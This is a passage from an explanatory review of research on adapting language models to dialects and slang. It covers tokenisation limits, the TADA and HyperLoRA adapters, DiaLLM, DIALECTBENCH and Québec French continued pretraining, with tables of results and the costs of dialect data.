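| Token boundaries | Hide half the tokeniser's vocabulary at random | "boot", "s" | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
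| Token boundaries | Make every letter a token | "b", "o", "o", "t", "s" | 5.4 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
| Token boundaries | Pig Latin | "ootsbay" | 9.3 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 23.1 |
| Parts of words | Drop grammatical endings | "boot" | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Parts of words | Exchange prefixes and suffixes | "absense" for "nonsense" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
| Whole words | Use a more specific word | "buskin" for "boot" | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
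| Whole words | Use the opposite | "cold" for "hot" | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

Trained on 264 sentences, BERT learned almost nothing about the replaced words or the exchanged prefixes. Increasing the training data from 2,641 to 26,415 sentences raised its scores on these three alterations by 10 to 21 points, but added only 0.8 points for the shifted alphabet and 3.5 for the swapped consonants. Srivastava and Chiang conclude that models can learn new words and meanings if given far more data, while more data does little for altered spelling.

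Multilingual BERT followed the same pattern. With the largest training set, it scored better than BERT on exchanged prefixes (41.7) and opposites (33.6) but worse on swapped consonants (13.2). The researchers suggest that a model trained on many languages ties words less rigidly to particular meanings.

The contrast is real, but the spelling scores hadn't clearly levelled off. On a stricter measure, which counts a word only if every token in it is right, BERT's score on swapped consonants rose from 2.4 to 9.8 between the two larger training sets, still far below the roughly 31 it reached on replaced words. All the scores come from single runs.

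Some of the relative scores overstate how well the models did. Srivastava and Chiang divide each score by the score on ordinary English after the same amount of training. On this measure, multilingual BERT reached 121 per cent for exchanged prefixes, with a score of 41.7 against 34.4 on ordinary English. But its score on ordinary English had fallen from 42.0 because it had overfitted, or adjusted too closely to the training sentences. Measured against the original 42.0, its score for exchanged prefixes is 99 per cent.

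### Why a respelled word is harder to learn than a new meaning

A person could undo the consonant swap after learning a few rules. BERT receives "poodz" as the fragments "p", "ood" and "z", without access to the individual letters. Learning that this sequence means "boots" helps it little with the next respelled word, which splits into different fragments.

Replacing a word with its opposite usually avoids the problem. "Hot" and "cold" are both common words with well-trained embeddings, so the network only has to learn that one now appears in place of the other. This takes many examples, but they all involve the same few tokens. Dropping grammatical endings is even easier because the shortened word, such as "boot", is already a familiar token, and 264 sentences were enough to raise BERT's score from 1.5 to 32.3.

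Fine-tuning does not change the tokeniser. When Kolla and colleagues added whole slang words to the tokeniser's vocabulary, scores fell. Srivastava and Chiang call for more flexible tokenisation, because neither more data nor ordinary fine-tuning gives the model access to individual letters.

The results are encouraging for slang that gives a familiar word another meaning, such as "gutted" or "sick", but discouraging for stretched or respelled words such as "wazzzup". It is harder to infer how much data real slang would require, because every sentence in the training sets was altered. When the researchers altered only half the sentences, scores were considerably lower, and real comments contain much less slang than that. If "gutted" in its British sense occurs in one comment in 5,000, then 26,415 comments contain about five examples.

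The test words were probably also easier to learn than slang. The researchers chose hidden words that all nine alterations would change. Few words have an opposite, a more specific equivalent, a grammatical ending and a replaceable prefix or suffix, so the test probably covered a small set of words that appeared often in training.

Srivastava and Chiang chose BERT partly because it is tiny by current standards. A larger model might already have learned some of the alterations in pretraining, and would then appear to adapt faster than it really did. Their results therefore apply to a small model, and a large model from 2026 might need less new text to adapt.

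### Adding a small part to a frozen model

Retraining all of a model's parameters is expensive. An adapter is a small trainable component that developers add to a model while keeping the original parameters fixed, or frozen. A common design takes a token's embedding h, compresses it into a shorter list of numbers, expands it again and adds the result to the original:

h′ = h + U f(Dh)

The matrix D compresses the embedding, U expands the result, and f is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts only D and U. If U contains only zeros, h′ equals h and the model works exactly as before. If D compresses embeddings from 768 numbers to 48, D and U together have about 74,000 parameters. Adapters for twelve transformer blocks then have about 0.9 million, less than 1 per cent of the model's 110 million.

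Held, Ziems and Yang (2023), in *TADA*, trained an adapter of this size for each of four English dialects. They started from 1,000 sentences in Standard American English and converted them with the rule-based program that later supplied the dialects for *DIA-HARM*. For each pair, they compared the frozen model's embedding of the standard sentence, s, with the adapted model's embedding of the converted sentence, d. Training reduced the distance between them:

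L = ‖s − d‖

If s were (1, 2) and d were (4, 6), the distance would be 5, and training would adjust the adapter to move d closer to s. A second network learned to tell the two kinds of embedding apart, and the adapter also learned to make them harder to distinguish. Removing this second network from training lowered the average score on African American English by 0.3 points, while removing the distance lowered it from 77.5 to 32.6.

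Because the converted sentence ends up close to where its standard English equivalent would be, developers can combine a dialect adapter with any number of existing classifiers for standard English. With TADA, covering seven tasks in four dialects takes seven task adapters and four dialect adapters instead of 28 separately trained versions.

### Adapting without any text in the dialect

TADA still needs sentences in each dialect. Xiao, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects*, tried to remove that requirement with a system called HyperLoRA. It builds on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Srivastava and Chiang also used. LoRA leaves a matrix W in the model frozen and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to it:

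W′ = W + UD

In HyperLoRA, a separate network called a hypernetwork generates U and D from a list of numbers describing the dialect. Each number shows how common one feature in the rule-based program's atlas is in that dialect. Xiao and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on converted sentences in four dialects, then gave it the description of a fifth.

Both groups tested RoBERTa on converted versions of seven of the language tests in GLUE. The table gives average scores. The starting scores differ because the groups used slightly different adapters for the tasks.

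| Dialect | Before TADA | After TADA | Before HyperLoRA | After HyperLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 74.7 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| Indian | 74.4 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 74.8 |
| Nigerian | 76.3 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| Singaporean | 70.9 | 74.8 | 72.1 | 72.5 |
| Chicano | not tested | not tested | 78.8 | 78.6 |

The average score on standard English in the TADA study was 83.5, so the adapters closed about a third of the gap for African American and Singaporean English and hardly any of it for Indian and Nigerian English. Most of the gains for African American and Singaporean English came from a single test, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. This test is awkward to convert because each altered sentence keeps the correct answer for the standard English original, even though its grammar has changed.

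On the sentiment test, TADA raised or lowered scores by at most 0.2 points. These adapters therefore do little to help a sentiment classifier, at least with the kind of grammatical change the program produces.

Held and colleagues believe that most of the dialect gap is already present in the pretrained model, because the gap was about nine points whether they fine-tuned the whole model or only adapters. But both versions had learned the tasks from standard English, so the task examples could also be responsible. Converting those examples to dialect raised the score for African American English to 80.8, less than three points below standard English. Converting the training examples for every task is more work than using TADA, but it helped more.

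Xiao and colleagues estimate that expert knowledge about a dialect is worth 250 annotated examples. That figure comes from one test, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, on which their HyperLoRA method improved scores by only 0.1 to 0.8 points. For African American and Singaporean English, the estimates were about 50 and 25 examples. Across seven tests and five dialects, only three of the 35 results improved by more than chance would readily explain.

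*DADA* trained nearly 200 adapters, each for a single linguistic feature, and combined them to suit a dialect. This improved performance in five varieties of English.

TADA and HyperLoRA both rely on the rule-based conversion program, so neither would help a model with "devo".

### DiaLLM and the gap between reading and writing a dialect

Current models can often understand a customer who writes "summat were up wi' the courier", but they answer in standard, American-leaning English. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) tried to improve both how well models understand dialect and how well they write it, using three openly available models: Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 (8 billion parameters each) and Gemma 3 (4 billion).

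Their training text came from the International Corpus of English, a collection of spoken and written English from many countries. They used 18 varieties with about 20 million tokens in all, ranging from 383,000 for Malaysia to 1.9 million for Hong Kong. Australia supplied 655,000 and India 1.6 million. The models went through three stages of training:

1. In continued pretraining, they predicted the next token in this text, and the training program adjusted all their parameters.
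2. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned from example answers to instructions. One set of models received ordinary answers. For another set, the rule-based program first converted the answers into Australian, Indian or northern British English.
3. In alignment, training made preferred kinds of answer more likely. One method used pairs of answers and marked the dialect version as the better one. Two other methods had the model write four answers to each prompt and reinforced those with a higher reward. The reward gave 80 per cent of its weight to dialect features found by a detection program and 20 per cent to keeping the meaning.

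The table shows the models trained on ordinary answers. The sentiment and sarcasm scores come from BESSTIE, the collection of Australian, British and Indian English. The GLUE score measures general language skills in standard English.

| Model | Test | Original | After continued pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Sentiment | 86.1 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3 | Sarcasm | 37.5 | 42.8 | 41.5 |
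| Qwen3 | GLUE | 68.4 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Sentiment | 87.1 | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | Sarcasm | 38.3 | 34.9 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | GLUE | 52.9 | 46.6 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 3 | Sentiment | 85.2 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Gemma 3 | Sarcasm | 34.4 | 12.5 | 25.8 |
| Gemma 3 | GLUE | 62.8 | 50.6 | 50.8 |

Only Qwen3 improved on regional sentiment and sarcasm. Llama ended slightly worse on sentiment and unchanged on sarcasm, and Gemma did worse on both. All three did worse on GLUE. The training text may be part of the reason, since Painter and colleagues describe the corpus as mostly formal and semi-formal, including legal proceedings, academic writing and scripted broadcasts. "Hospo workers" and "warra" are unlikely to appear often in such text.

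Alignment changed these scores only slightly and inconsistently, but it visibly changed what the models wrote. Painter and colleagues call this the robustness-generation gap. To test the writing, they gave Llama 25 casual prompts, such as a request for a comfort meal, and asked two people familiar with each variety which of two answers sounded more dialectal. Excluding ties, the judges chose the model fine-tuned on converted answers over the ordinary model 84 per cent of the time for Indian English and 87 per cent for northern British English. For Australian English, the figure was 48 per cent, no better than chance, and the two judges agreed with each other hardly more often than chance.

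The training method with the highest dialect reward produced the answers judges least often chose as the most dialectal. The reward came from counting features listed in an atlas, and a text can contain many of them without resembling anyone's speech. One model wrote of advice that must "align with me core values", using the northern "me" for "my" in corporate prose. The researchers' examples of Australian features include "youself", which looks like a spelling mistake.

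In a separate count, 38 per cent of the answers meant to be Indian English contained at least one recognisable marker of the variety, compared with 10 per cent for northern British and 3 per cent for Australian English. Developers of a classifier can probably skip the alignment stage because a classifier doesn't need to write any of these varieties, but the writing also matters for a chatbot that talks to the public.

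### A gap that remains after training on the dialect

More training on a dialect can raise a model's scores without bringing them level with those for the standard language. Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024), in *DIALECTBENCH*, measured this across 281 varieties in 40 groups of related languages. They defined the gap as the shortfall relative to the standard variety:

gap = (standard score − dialect score) / standard score

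They first trained models on English and tested them on other languages and their dialects. They then trained a separate model on each variety that had suitable data, both for identifying each word's part of speech and for working out which words in a sentence depend on which. The average gap hardly changed for parts of speech, going from 6.7 to 6.2 per cent, but it grew from 15.7 to 26.4 per cent for dependencies between words.

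Training can raise the scores of both a standard language and its dialect while widening the gap between them. Suppose, as an invented example, that the standard language scores 60 and the dialect 51, 15 per cent lower. After training on each variety's own text, the scores are 90 and 66. The dialect has gained 15 points but is now 27 per cent behind, because the standard language had more and better training data. Faisal and colleagues attribute their result to this kind of unevenness in the data. Multilingual BERT's average score on dependency parsing still rose, from 61.6 to 76.2.

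Some of the gap came from failed training. XLM-R, another multilingual model, dropped from 56.1 to 8.3 on a Norwegian collection after training on it, while multilingual BERT reached 78.4. The researchers suspect that their training settings were unsuitable for XLM-R. They also had no sentiment or abuse test with a separate model for each dialect, so their result is evidence about grammar and only indirect evidence about slang.

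### When twice the text adds nothing

The newest evidence on the quantity of training text is about French. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each on 30 million tokens of Québec text. They then tested whether the models could choose the meaning of each of 4,633 Québec expressions from ten definitions.

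The weakest model, the French-English CroissantLLM, improved from 27.5 to 35.7 when all the text was formal. The two strongest models fell from 39.1 to 36.9 and from 35.9 to 34.5 after training. The researchers used LoRA with the same settings for every model, and they warn that it may have been too gentle for the larger ones.

CroissantLLM scored 33.7 after training on 30 million tokens of half formal and half informal text, and 33.8 after 60 million tokens of the same mixture. Most of the benefit came from literature. Replacing the literature with other text lowered the score to 28.3, close to its starting value. Leaving out Wikipedia, a source twice as large, made no difference.

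Informal text may cancel out some of the gain. If the researchers kept their usual proportions, the 60 million tokens contained about as much literature as the 30 million formal tokens that raised the score to 35.7. In that case, the extra 30 million tokens from forums and social media apparently lowered the score by two points. Training on informal text alone lowered the scores of eight of the nine models.

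That is less surprising if, as Khan and colleagues suggest, the test covers mainly traditional expressions, which are more common in old novels than on a car forum. *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, an earlier study by the same group (Khan, Saidani and colleagues, 2025), dates the books to between 1800 and 1960. Forum posts might well be better training text for a classifier that has to understand teenagers in Montréal, but neither study tested this.

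These results fit Srivastava and Chiang's experiments better than they first appear to. In the altered English, using ten times as many sentences gave the model roughly ten times as many examples of the tested words. Doubling the Québec mixture added many millions of tokens, but the tested expressions were probably rare in them. Developers could better estimate how much dialect text they need by counting how often the relevant expressions occur in it than by counting its tokens.

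### What dialect training costs

HyperLoRA used no text in the target dialect, TADA used 1,000 converted sentences, DiaLLM used about a million tokens per variety, and the Québec French experiment used 30 million. Developers of models for other languages have used far more. The 2025 Québec study lists 340 million tokens for Galician, 4.2 billion for Basque and at least 600 billion for Arabic. Most English dialects have far less cleaned and labelled text than this. Painter and colleagues could not obtain some parts of the International Corpus of English, and cleaning removed almost half of what they did obtain.

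Training on dialect text or altered English can also weaken a model's other abilities. An adapter limits the damage because developers can switch it off for posts in standard English, but the system must then determine which variety each post is in. That is difficult with short texts, as the disagreements between BESSTIE's annotators showed. DiaLLM changed the models' own parameters, and Gemma scored 12 points lower on GLUE after fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on one country's sarcasm likewise became worse at recognising sarcasm from elsewhere.

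An average can hide such losses. When CroissantLLM achieved its best result on Québec expressions, its score on a test of reading comprehension in standard French fell from 56.2 to 37.7. The test has equal numbers of yes and no answers, and a program that always answered "yes" would score 33. When the researchers replaced half of a mixed Québec training text with ordinary French, comprehension recovered from 40.8 to 50.1 and the score on Québec expressions held steady. This is a simple precaution, but it also lowered the model's score on a sentiment test based on film reviews by almost eight points.

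None of these researchers measured how quickly slang makes a collection out of date, but the dates of their sources give some idea. Linguists had published descriptions of the International Corpus of English by 1996, so its older parts can't contain "doomscrolling". In the Québec collection, only the Reddit comments come entirely from 2025, and they make up 2 per cent of the text. Old sources matter less for established words such as "gutted" and for regional grammar, which usually changes slowly.

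Repeating the training takes little time compared with preparing the data. Held and colleagues trained a TADA adapter in about 30 minutes on one graphics card. To keep a classifier up to date with slang, somebody would have to keep collecting recent posts from each region, check that the new words occur in them often enough, and label a fresh sample for testing.
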